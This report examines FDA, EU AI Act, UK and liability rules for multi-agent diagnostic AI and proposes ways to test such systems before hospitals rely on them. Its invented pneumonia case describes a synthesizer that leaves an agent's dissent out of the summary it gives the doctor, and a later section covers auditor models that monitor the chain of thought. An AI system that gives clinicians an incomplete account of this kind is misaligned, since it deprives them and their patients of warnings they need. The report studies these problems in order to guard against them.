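1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns or signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
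2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

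Software that fails any of these conditions is a device. Its maker has to follow the FDA's rules for devices, which often require clearance or approval before selling it. A device doesn't have to meet the independent-review condition, so an opaque program can reach hospitals if the FDA accepts the evidence that it is safe and effective.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads the statute's four conditions. The agency issued it on January 29 to replace a version published three weeks earlier. The guidance is not binding, and a developer may satisfy the statute in another way. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, thought the FDA had added conditions that were not in the statute. According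 to the National Law Review (2026), the agency has now relaxed some positions it was still defending in January 2025, mostly about what counts as a recommendation.

### Images, single answers and urgent decisions

A program that measures a nodule on a CT scan is a device, but one that works from the radiologist's written report may be exempt. Similarly, a single blood pressure reading is medical information, but hourly readings of pulse and oxygen form a pattern, and software that analyses them is a device. Tree-of-Reasoning's radiology agent would meet the image condition because it reads only the written report, but an otherwise identical system whose agent looked at the scan would fail it.

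The FDA prefers software that offers options, such as a list of possible diagnoses, ranked or unranked. A program that returns one specific diagnosis or instruction normally fails the condition on recommendations. Since January 2026, however, the FDA has said it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, although such software is still legally a device.

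The guidance pairs programs that would benefit from this policy with close variants that would not:

| The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules | The FDA still regulates the variant |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts the risk for the next 24 hours |
| Summarises a radiologist's findings and recommends a diagnosis based on guidelines | Analyses the image itself to produce the findings |
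| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends a pathway for acute back pain after an injury |
| Lists possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, or gives only one if the alternatives are highly improbable | Establishes a definitive diagnosis from images or waveforms |

Ranked lists may fit the statute better than they help doctors, because the radiologists in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues usually accepted the first choice on a list even when it was wrong.

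Software for urgent decisions fails the independent-review condition, however well it explains its recommendations. The FDA considers that a clinician making a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that automation bias increases under such pressure. The agency used to raise urgency under the condition on recommendations too, but it has dropped most of those references.

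### What the FDA asks developers to disclose

For software that supports non-urgent decisions, the FDA recommends that developers provide four kinds of information. The developer should identify the intended users, patients and purpose. It should state what data the software needs, why they matter and how to obtain them. It should explain in plain language how it built and tested the algorithm, with enough detail about the data and results for a doctor to judge whether they apply to her patients. The output for each patient should include the relevant facts and anything unknown, such as a missing test result.

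Most of this describes the software in general and could go in a manual. The information about the individual patient is closer to what a doctor would call an explanation. The FDA adds that it helps the doctor to see how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching items in the record to criteria in a guideline. To avoid overloading clinicians, developers should put the facts that matter most to the decision first and make further detail available. Some developers may need to run usability tests to check whether clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation.

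Two of the agency's examples show how software can fail to give clinicians enough information to review its recommendations. One program suggests follow-up after a mammogram and comes with a description of its purpose, its users and the 100,000 cases it was trained on. It still counts as a device because the clinician can't tell which items in the record it considered or which variables most influenced its recommendations. The developer also hasn't disclosed how the cases were distributed across hospitals and ethnic groups, or whether it tested the program on separate data. Another program ranks treatments for depression using published studies. It fails because it neither supplies the full studies nor identifies the ones that best match the patient.

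When the FDA asks which variables influenced a recommendation, it is asking for a faithful explanation, although it does not use that term or specify a test for faithfulness. A developer could satisfy the guidance fairly easily with a program that applies written criteria. But the reasons a language model displays may leave out a cue that changed its answer, and the developer may not know.

### The omitted dissent under the American test

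The invented system that diagnosed pneumonia in the man with the plaster cast would probably count as a medical device even if its summary had reported the dissent, because it supported an urgent decision. The man was in an emergency department with an oxygen saturation of 90%, and the choice between antibiotics and a scan could not wait long. The FDA classifies software that looks for a possible heart attack in ECG reports and blood results as a device, partly because it also supports urgent decisions.

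If a clinic instead used the system for patients who had been coughing for weeks, and the imaging agent read only written reports, the exemption would depend on the form of the answer and on what the doctor could review. A summary that gave only "pneumonia" would fit the FDA's example if the alternatives were highly improbable. The developer would have trouble showing that they were if one of three agents still supported another diagnosis, because someone would have to rule out that diagnosis even though the agent may be wrong.

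Whether the summary would meet the independent-review condition depends on what "basis" means. The more natural reading includes the minority opinion, because the FDA also asks for unknowns that the doctor should consider when applying her own judgement, and an unexcluded diagnosis that a test could settle seems to be one. On this reading, the developer should report the dissent on the screen. Storing it in a trace that few doctors open would not be enough, since under the guidance developers should put decision-relevant information first. The developer could argue for a narrower reading, in which the minority opinion was not part of the basis because the system reports the majority diagnosis.

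The guidance has no example with several AI agents, so a developer can't be sure the FDA would agree. It also leaves open how to treat text that one agent passes to another. Under the condition on medical information, the FDA expects reference material to be accurate, reliable, independently verified and free of material omissions. A medical guideline would usually qualify, but a language model's opinion about a laboratory result might not. The Wikipedia passages that Tree-of-Reasoning's agents can retrieve might not qualify either.

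### Federal rules for hospital record software

Another American rule comes from ASTP/ONC, the federal health-IT office, which runs a voluntary certification programme for electronic record systems. JD Supra's *Understanding ONC's Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework* explains that the rule took effect in March 2024 and required compliance from December 31 of that year. As Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026) notes, it applies to predictive tools that developers supply as part of certified software. Developers must disclose details of how they built and tested these tools, which the office calls an AI "model card". A hospital that buys a diagnostic system separately may therefore receive no model card.

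ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a proposed rule known as HTI-5, would abolish the model card requirement as part of a plan to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, the office cites a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. ASTP/ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* sets the change for the day a final rule takes effect, so the proposal alone does not end the existing duty.

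The complaint about the usefulness of model cards is partly fair. A model card describes the tool in general, and the doctor would not have learned about the plaster cast from it. But it could help a hospital decide whether to buy the tool or how to test it, and a proposal to remove model cards would leave buyers to negotiate for that information themselves.

### The European AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most of its duties on "providers", which develop or sell AI systems, and "deployers", such as hospitals, which use them. Three of its articles most directly concern explanation.

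Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. In the wording adopted in 2024, the provider's instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations and known risks. They must also describe any features that help explain an output, but the article does not require every system to have such features.

Article 14, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's capacities and limitations, notice malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or override the output. For a doctor, this goes further than the American condition in one way, because it covers how the system performs as well as the basis for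 a particular recommendation.

Article 86, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, gives rights to the person affected by a decision, who in a hospital would usually be the patient. If a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful, that person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The hospital could answer much of this without access to the model's workings, by explaining how the doctor used the AI's advice and why she chose the treatment.

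Most diagnostic systems, however, fall outside Article 86. It covers only uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency patient triage and decisions about eligibility for public healthcare. Diagnostic software is usually classed as high-risk because it is a medical device, not because it appears in Annex III. A patient could therefore have a right to an explanation when software triages her in an emergency but not when it diagnoses her illness.

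EU data protection law may sometimes fill this gap. AlgoSoc, a research group on algorithms and society, points out that Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, and identifies a similar right in the General Data Protection Regulation. That right concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, so it would normally not cover a diagnosis that a doctor has properly reviewed. But in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. It remains open whether a diagnosis that a doctor simply accepts should count in the same way.

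### Medical device law and the new dates

According to guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025), a medical AI system is high-risk under the AI Act's product rules if it is a medical device (or a safety component of one) and device law requires an outside body to assess it. Device law generally puts software that informs diagnostic decisions in class IIa or higher, where that assessment is compulsory, so most commercial diagnostic AI meets both conditions. Being high-risk under the AI Act does not move a system into a higher device class.

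A hospital that builds a system for its own use can fall outside these rules. The MDCG table lists in-house devices that meet the conditions in device law as not high-risk under this part of the Act, because no outside body assesses them. Two patients could therefore receive advice from nearly identical multi-agent systems, but Articles 13 and 14 would cover only the system that a company had sold.

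The EU changed the timetable in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

| Rule | Who benefits | Does it cover a commercial diagnostic device? | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13, information | The hospital and its staff | Usually | August 2, 2028 |
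| Article 14, human oversight | The clinician overseeing the system | Usually | August 2, 2028 |
| Article 86, explanation | The affected person | Only if the use is also in Annex III | August 2, 2026, but the classification rules for Annex III apply from December 2, 2027 |

The right to an explanation under Article 86 took effect in August 2026, 16 months before the rules that make the listed systems high-risk will apply. This is because the Omnibus postponed only parts of Chapter III of the Act, and the European Commission's *Article 86* places the right in Chapter IX. A patient who asks for an explanation now could face a dispute over whether any system yet qualifies.

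Many existing products will also be exempt for longer. If a company has lawfully put one unit of a system on the market before the 2028 date, it can keep selling that system without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes. For a multi-agent system, much depends on what counts as a significant change. Replacing the language model behind every agent seems an obvious candidate, but rewriting the synthesizer's instructions could change what doctors see just as much.

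The Omnibus may also narrow the duties. It requires the European Commission to specify by August 2027 where other product laws already protect people equally well, so that parts of the AI Act, including Articles 13 and 14, can be limited for those products. Medical devices are eligible for these limits. Taylor Wessing's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices and IVDs Confirmed as High Risk* (2026) describes a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 that would make device law the main framework for medical AI. Hospitals therefore know when the oversight rules should begin, but not exactly which ones will remain.

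### The omitted dissent under the European test

A doctor who sees only "pneumonia" can't tell whether the agents all agreed or split 2–1. If split votes are more often wrong, she lacks information she needs to interpret the answer. Under Article 14, she has a good argument that the developer should display the vote, particularly if the developer found this pattern in its own tests.

In the developer's defence, the article requires measures that are appropriate and proportionate, and the instructions might state that the summary reports only the majority view. A doctor who had read them would know about this limitation, but not that it mattered for this patient. *EU AI Act Human Oversight*, a compliance guide, is stricter. It counts a settled answer with no sign of uncertainty as a failure to address automation bias, and recommends testing explanations with the people who will oversee the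 system. The guide is one reading of the law and has no official force.

The requirement to make people aware of automation bias may be hard to enforce. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal paper, argues that the Act concentrates on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. An on-screen warning would make the doctor aware that she might accept advice too readily, but it would not give her time to open the trace, and it would not tell her which agents were involved.

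The Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. It does not settle whether those records must include every agent's opinion or only technical events, such as when the system ran. An investigator would need the opinions to find out that the history agent had twice requested a CT scan.

### Britain and the World Health Organization

The AI Act does not apply in Great Britain, where the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates diagnostic software under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. In June 2024, the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada published joint, non-binding principles on transparency for devices that use machine learning. Under these principles, developers should communicate a device's purpose, development, performance and, when available, its logic. The qualifier "when available" allows for devices whose outputs cannot be explained.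 In 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

The World Health Organization (WHO) can advise governments but can't regulate devices. Its 2021 guidance on AI for health includes transparency, explainability and intelligibility among six ethical principles. It recommends explaining AI as far as possible, in a way that suits the people receiving the explanation. The WHO's 2024 guidance on large multimodal models also warns about automation bias. Both documents give developers good reason to report an agent's dissent, but a patient could not sue a developer for ignoring the guidance.

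### Liability for following or overriding advice

Whether a doctor must compensate a patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis is usually a matter of negligence law, and none of these rules covers it. The patient has to show that her care fell below the required standard and that this caused the harm.

The main English precedents predate diagnostic AI. *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957) established that a doctor is not negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords added that a court can reject that opinion if it has no logical basis. A court applying these cases to the man with the plaster cast would ask whether a responsible doctor who had his record could have treated him for pneumonia without checking for a clot. The program's advice might help explain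 the doctor's decision, but the cast was in the record whether or not the summary mentioned it.

Much legal writing about AI and malpractice is prediction. Mello and Guha (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2024) found so little American case law on AI that they turned to decisions about injuries involving other software. Price, Gerke and Cohen (*JAMA*, 2019) predicted that American doctors would generally be safe from liability if they followed standard care, even when an AI had correctly recommended something else. They warned that this would encourage doctors to use AI only to confirm what they already planned to do.

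In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested how jurors might judge a doctor who received advice from an AI. They had 2,000 American adults read about a doctor who accepted or rejected the advice and whose patient was then harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably if she had accepted the advice. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting it did not protect her in the same way. Participants responded to short written cases, without hearing from lawyers or expert witnesses or deliberating as a jury.

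If the doctor follows a summary that omits a dissent and the man has a clot, her lawyer can point out that the system withheld a warning. The patient's lawyer can reply that she should have noticed the cast without the warning. If she overrides the summary and orders a scan, and it is clear, she probably faces little legal risk, because checking for a clot was reasonable on the facts she had. The American exemption could count against her, because it rests on the assumption that she relies on her own judgement and can review the basis for the software's recommendations. A court might be less willing to accept that assumption if the hospital's software had withheld the trace from her.

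The developer may be liable too. A new EU directive on product liability treats software as a product and covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026. Courts will be able to order a company to disclose relevant evidence. In technically complex cases, they can also presume a defect if the patient shows that one is likely but would find it excessively difficult to prove. The trace could then be important evidence, since it would show that the system produced a warning and the synthesizer left it out.

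## What should be shown before a hospital relies on a multi-agent system?

A hospital can't learn from a regulator's clearance whether its own doctors will notice when the agents are wrong. Researchers and expert groups have published recommendations that go further than the law, but most don't set a pass mark. Before using these recommendations, a hospital has to turn them into claims that a test could prove false.

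### What the guidelines ask for

The broadest set of recommendations is *FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025), in which 117 experts from 50 countries agreed on 30 practices for medical AI. They graded each practice as "recommended" or "highly recommended", separately for research prototypes and for tools that will affect patients. For the latter, they highly recommend local validation, logs, regular audits and tests of clinical benefit. They only "recommend" evaluating explanations with users, even though they call explainability critical for AI diagnosis in one of their examples.

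Other guidelines list what researchers should report but don't define what result is good enough. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers small, early studies in live care. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces its 27-item checklist, which includes the system's intended users and its place in the care pathway. According to *New reporting guidelines for healthcare AIs released*, the drafters left out the interpretability of outputs because a system's clinical value may not depend on it, and users' trust because there is no accepted way to measure it.

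Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020) set out CONSORT-AI, a guideline for reporting randomised trials of AI interventions, in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*. The guideline covers how people interact with the AI, what skills they need and how the AI's errors arose, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, a 2026 review.

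Fan and colleagues find that no reporting guideline yet fully covers the features specific to agents, such as their tools, their traces and the messages they exchange. They suggest additions, such as having trial reports name each agent's version and the actions it may take, and having early clinical studies log every time a clinician overrode the system or the system declined to answer. *AGENT-O* (2026) proposes a standard "Agent Card" that describes a health AI system's specifications, clinical use, evidence and limits in a form that software can search. The card would help a hospital compare products, but it can't show that an agent's stated reasons are faithful.

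The table turns the recommendations into testable claims.

| Claim | A possible test | Who asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Each finding on the screen matches its source | Check a sample against the records and documents | Fan and colleagues |
| The stated reasons affect the answer | Change a fact or add a cue, then rerun the case | Lekadir and colleagues ask for tests of an explanation's correctness but leave the method open |
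| Dissent and contradictions reach the clinician | Compare the screen with the trace | Fan and colleagues |
| The same case gets the same answer | Rerun it many times | Lekadir and colleagues ask for repeatability tests |
| Clinicians catch more errors without rejecting more good advice | Randomised trial with known errors | Fan and colleagues want studies to measure both kinds of mistake; Lekadir and colleagues want the effect on clinical performance |
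| The system works on this hospital's patients | Run it without showing staff the output | Both |
| Staff can reconstruct a past case | Try it with a sample of logs | Both |
| The hospital knows when to stop | Agree on a limit in advance | Fan and colleagues; Lekadir and colleagues list shutdown as one response to risk |

### Testing the system before any doctor sees it

Citation precision and citation recall measure how well findings link to their sources. Precision is the share of links whose source supports the claim, and recall is the share of claims that have a supporting source. If a summary makes ten claims and gives eight of them one link each, but only six of the linked sources support their claims, its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%. Fan and colleagues stress that a cited claim is source-grounded only if the source is also current, authoritative and relevant to the question.

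Testing the stated reasons is harder. Developers can add a cue such as "probably a clot" to the input and, when the answer changes, count how often the stated reasons include the cue. In a multi-agent system, they can also alter the messages between agents, for example by deleting the laboratory agent's opinion after the first round and letting the others continue. If the final votes never change, the discussion probably has little effect on them.

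Fan and colleagues prefer auditing agents' observable actions to relying on what they call "unverifiable internal reasoning traces". This is sensible for an investigator, who can use a log to establish that the imaging agent never opened the scan. But a doctor who sees a written reason will tend to treat it as the system's real reason, so a developer who displays reasons should either test them or label them as arguments for the diagnosis.

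Reviewers can test whether dissent reaches clinicians by collecting the cases in which an agent still supported another diagnosis after the last round, then counting how many of the screens reported it. Contradictions in the evidence need a different method, which Fan and colleagues call fault injection. Testers might change the D-dimer result to normal in one agent's copy of the record and leave it raised in another's. A system that uses either value without a warning fails. Many may well fail, since language models often elaborated on fabricated details in a case instead of questioning them in research that Fan and colleagues cite.

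Rerunning a case shows how consistent the system's diagnosis is. Suppose a system returns pneumonia in eight of ten runs and pulmonary embolism in two. Two runs would disagree about 32% of the time (1 − 0.8² − 0.2²), and the diagnosis the doctor saw would depend partly on luck. A developer can make the answers almost perfectly repeatable by removing the randomness from the models, but the diagnosis might still depend on which agent writes first. The test should therefore also vary the order of the agents and the wording of the record. This test does not measure accuracy, because a system can give the same wrong diagnosis every time.

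### Evidence links and displays of dissent

Evidence links are probably the most useful of the technical proposals for the effort they require. A doctor can click on "hazy patch" and read the X-ray report without knowing anything about the model. But links don't show what the summary leaves out. In the invented case of the man with the plaster cast, every finding in the summary would have had a good link, and the cast would still have been missing from it. Fan and colleagues suggest omission checklists, which could list important findings in the record that the summary doesn't mention. Somebody would have to decide which findings are important, though, and a list of 40 unused findings would be no help in an emergency department.

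Fan and colleagues also recommend that screens show unresolved disagreement. They worry that agents' multistep conclusions appear procedurally rigorous, which could worsen automation bias. A bare count is the simplest display, but it gives a doctor less to act on than a line naming the other diagnosis, the finding behind it and the test that would decide between the diagnoses.

Disagreement among agents isn't always informative. MAI-DxO has an agent whose job is to argue against the leading diagnosis, so its objection may only show that it followed its instructions. If a developer's tests don't show that answers are wrong more often when agents disagree than when they agree, showing clinicians the disagreement will mostly add noise.

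Even useful dissent has a price in extra tests. One way to weigh it is net benefit, a measure that Fan and colleagues recommend when a prediction leads to a clearly defined action:

net benefit = true positives ÷ n − (false positives ÷ n) × p ÷ (1 − p)

Here n is the number of patients and p is the lowest risk of a clot at which a doctor would order a scan. Suppose showing dissent leads to 68 more CT scans per 1,000 patients, of which eight find a clot and 60 are clear. If doctors would accept 19 clear scans to find one clot, p is 5% and the gain is 8 − 60 ÷ 19, or about five per 1,000 patients. This is equivalent to finding five more clots with no unnecessary scans. If doctors would accept only five clear scans per clot, showing dissent does more harm than good (8 − 60 ÷ 5 = −4).

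### Explanations with a guarantee

Sonna and Grastien (2026), in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, use formal abductive explanations, which are faithful by construction. Each explanation is a minimal set of facts about a patient that guarantees the model's answer. Any other patient who shares those facts will get the same answer, whatever else is in the record.

Take a simple program that warns of a clot if a patient has at least two of three signs: a recent cast, a fast heart rate and low oxygen. Our patient has all three. To find an explanation, an algorithm tries to drop each sign in turn. It drops the cast, since everyone with the other two signs still gets a warning. It keeps the fast heart rate, because a patient with only low oxygen would get no warning, and it keeps low oxygen for the same reason. The explanation is therefore "fast heart rate and low oxygen". If the algorithm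 had tried to drop low oxygen first, the explanation would have been the cast and the fast heart rate. An explanation found this way is always enough to trigger the warning, but several can be equally correct, and a doctor who sees one may think it is the only one.

Sonna and Grastien's audit could expose a model that reaches the right answer without the finding a doctor considers decisive. They search for an explanation that omits this finding, and if one exists, they count the case as misaligned with clinical reasoning. They tested the audit on simple models and two small datasets, one of 569 breast tumour samples and one of 303 heart patients, and no clinicians took part. Their medical results also need caution, because the two classes in the breast cancer results may be swapped. In the rule they extracted, a low number of concave points in cell outlines is part of a sure sign of cancer,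 but a pathologist would expect the opposite.

The larger problem is that the algorithm has to establish what the model would do for every possible patient who shares the remaining facts. The heart disease data has thirteen yes-or-no items, which allow 8,192 combinations. But a language model reads free text, and nobody has a practical way to check every record a hospital could write.

A hospital could still apply the method to the last step of a multi-agent system if that step is a fixed rule. For the man with the plaster cast, the minimal explanation of the majority vote is that the imaging and laboratory agents chose pneumonia. Given those two votes, the third can't change the result. Because the explanation is minimal, it leaves out the request for a CT scan, so the hospital would have to report the dissent alongside it.

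### A second AI as auditor

A separate model can read the trace and flag suspicious answers, which costs much less than having a doctor do it. In Linzmayer and Elhadad's experiment, such an auditor caught 78% of one model's misled answers when it read the full chain of thought but at most 32% when it saw only the responses, with false alarms on 5% of normal answers.

The usefulness of those rates depends on how common the errors are. If 50 answers in 1,000 are misled, an auditor with the full text would flag 39 of them, along with about 48 sound answers. An auditor with only the responses would flag 16 at best, along with about 48 sound answers, so three in four alarms would be false. Doctors who see that many false alarms may stop reading the alarms.

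Fan and colleagues add that models acting as judges tend to favour longer answers, answers in certain positions and their own output. An auditor that runs on the same model as the agents might therefore approve mistakes it would have made. Fan and colleagues want developers to show that a judging model agrees with clinicians before treating its scores as a main result. A hospital could check this by having doctors review a random sample of the answers the auditor passed, as well as the ones it flagged.

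### An acceptance trial

None of these tests involves a doctor making a decision, so a hospital also needs a trial in which clinicians make decisions using answers that the investigators already know to be right or wrong.

A workable design would randomly assign doctors to one of two arms. Every doctor would read the same 48 cases with the same answers from the same system, 12 of them wrong. One arm would get only the final answers, and the other would also get evidence links and any remaining dissent. The 12 wrong answers, called seeded errors, should be mistakes the system made in earlier testing, with the explanations it gave then, because an error invented for the trial might be too easy to spot. Some should be cases in which all the agents agreed on the wrong diagnosis, since a display of dissent can't help there and the absence of any warning might reassure the doctor.

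The trial also has to define "caught". A doctor who writes "pneumonia" but orders the CT scan has protected her patient, so that should count. Doctors should have only as much time as a real consultation allows, which the hospital can measure beforehand.

Suppose doctors who see only the answer catch 60% of the errors, and the hospital wants to know whether the fuller display raises this to 75%. Trials like this usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. They also usually test at the 5% level, which means a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. The number of independent assessments needed in each arm is

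n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.60, p₂ is 0.75 and p̄ is their average. This gives about 152.

But 12 assessments by one doctor aren't independent, because a careful doctor tends to do well on all of them. The intraclass correlation measures this dependence. It is 0 if a doctor's result on one case doesn't help predict her result on another, and 1 if each doctor catches either every error or none. At a correlation of 0.1, the trial needs 1 + (12 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.1 times as many assessments, or about 319 per arm. At 12 assessments each, that takes 27 doctors per arm, or 54 in all.

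Testing the other half of the claim, that doctors don't reject more good advice, requires more doctors. Suppose they accept 90% of correct answers without the display. Ruling out a drop of more than five points, with the same power and a 2.5% risk of wrongly passing a display that causes such a drop, requires about 566 independent assessments per arm. Each doctor reads 36 correct answers, so the multiplier is 4.5 and the trial needs 71 doctors per arm. With 27 per arm, it could rule out only drops of more than about eight points, and so could miss a larger drop than most hospitals would want to overlook.

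A rise of 15 points is also optimistic. In Kayser and colleagues' study, adding a heat map to the text made a difference of 7.3 points when the advice was wrong. To detect a rise of 7.5 points from 60%, the trial would need about 113 doctors in each arm. Few hospitals could recruit that many, so several would have to run the trial together.

Two features of the design could make the results misleading. If every doctor reads the same 12 errors, the result may depend on those particular cases, so it would be better to draw each doctor's set from a larger pool and account for differences between cases in the analysis. Doctors may also be more wary of a system that is wrong a quarter of the time than they would be of a more accurate one on the ward.

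If the fuller display makes no difference, the hospital could show the plain answer and save reading time. That would fit the DECIDE-AI drafters' view that clinical value may not depend on interpretability. If the display passes, the next step is a trial with patients. The radiotherapy review argues that studies should document how clinicians review, override or act on recommendations without waiting until accuracy is established.

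### Local checks, updates and a rule for stopping

Before the acceptance trial, a hospital can run the system on its current patients without showing the output to staff, which Fan and colleagues call silent deployment. This measures local accuracy and how often the agents disagree, and it provides real errors to use in the trial. Studies still rarely get this close to practice. Fan and colleagues cite a review of 519 evaluations of language models in healthcare, only 5% of which used real patient care data.

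Once the system is in use, Lekadir and colleagues want logs of users' main actions, the AI's predictions and the clinical decisions that followed. For agents, Fan and colleagues would add the tools called, the evidence retrieved and the intermediate outputs. The hospital should also store what appeared on the screen, so that people can later check whether the doctor saw the dissent. These records put more copies of patients' data in more places, so access to them needs to be limited too.

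Updates are a bigger problem for multi-agent systems than for most medical software, since one new language model can change every agent at once. Lekadir and colleagues give yearly audits as an example, but a supplier may replace the model several times a year. Fan and colleagues call for hospitals to set update procedures in advance, including a way to return to the previous version. A hospital could keep a private set of local cases and rerun the system tests on them before accepting any change. It would have to repeat the trial with doctors only if the display or the kind of errors changed.

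Fan and colleagues also ask for criteria for suspending or withdrawing a system, but they don't propose a threshold. For example, suppose the system made serious errors in 4% of cases during the silent run, and doctors now review a random 100 cases each month. The hospital could agree to suspend the system if they find nine or more serious errors in a month. If the true rate is still 4%, this would happen by chance in about 2% of months. If the rate had tripled to 12%, it would happen in about 86% of months. Some events, such as mixing up two patients' records, should stop the system at once. Someone also needs the authority to switch it off, and the ward needs a plan for working without it.

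### The cost of waiting

An obvious objection is that gathering this evidence takes time, and patients may suffer from the delay. On difficult published cases, MAI-DxO was more than twice as accurate as doctors with reference materials. If even part of that advantage carries over to ordinary patients, a hospital that spends two years on trials will miss diagnoses that the system would have made. The model in the trial may also be obsolete by the time the results appear. Lekadir and colleagues faced a similar problem when they considered recommending that third parties conduct the clinical evaluations, which they judged impractical at scale, especially where resources are limited.

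The usual reply is to scale the demands to the risk. Fan and colleagues argue that a system that retrieves information or drafts notes needs different validation from one that starts actions or talks to patients. A tool that suggests extra diagnoses to a clinic doctor, who can confirm any of them with a safe test, might need only the system tests, a silent run and monitoring. One that gives a single answer in an emergency department should pass the full trial first. Hospitals can share that trial and do only the local checks themselves. The system tests are mostly automatic, so a developer could finish them in days.

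That answers most of the objection, but it makes the choice of risk level very important, and developers have a commercial reason to choose a low one. Software described as suggesting diagnoses for consideration is in effect giving a single answer if doctors nearly always accept its first suggestion. The hospital can check this by counting in its own logs how often doctors change the answer. If they almost never do, even when it is wrong, the system belongs at the higher risk level whatever its label.
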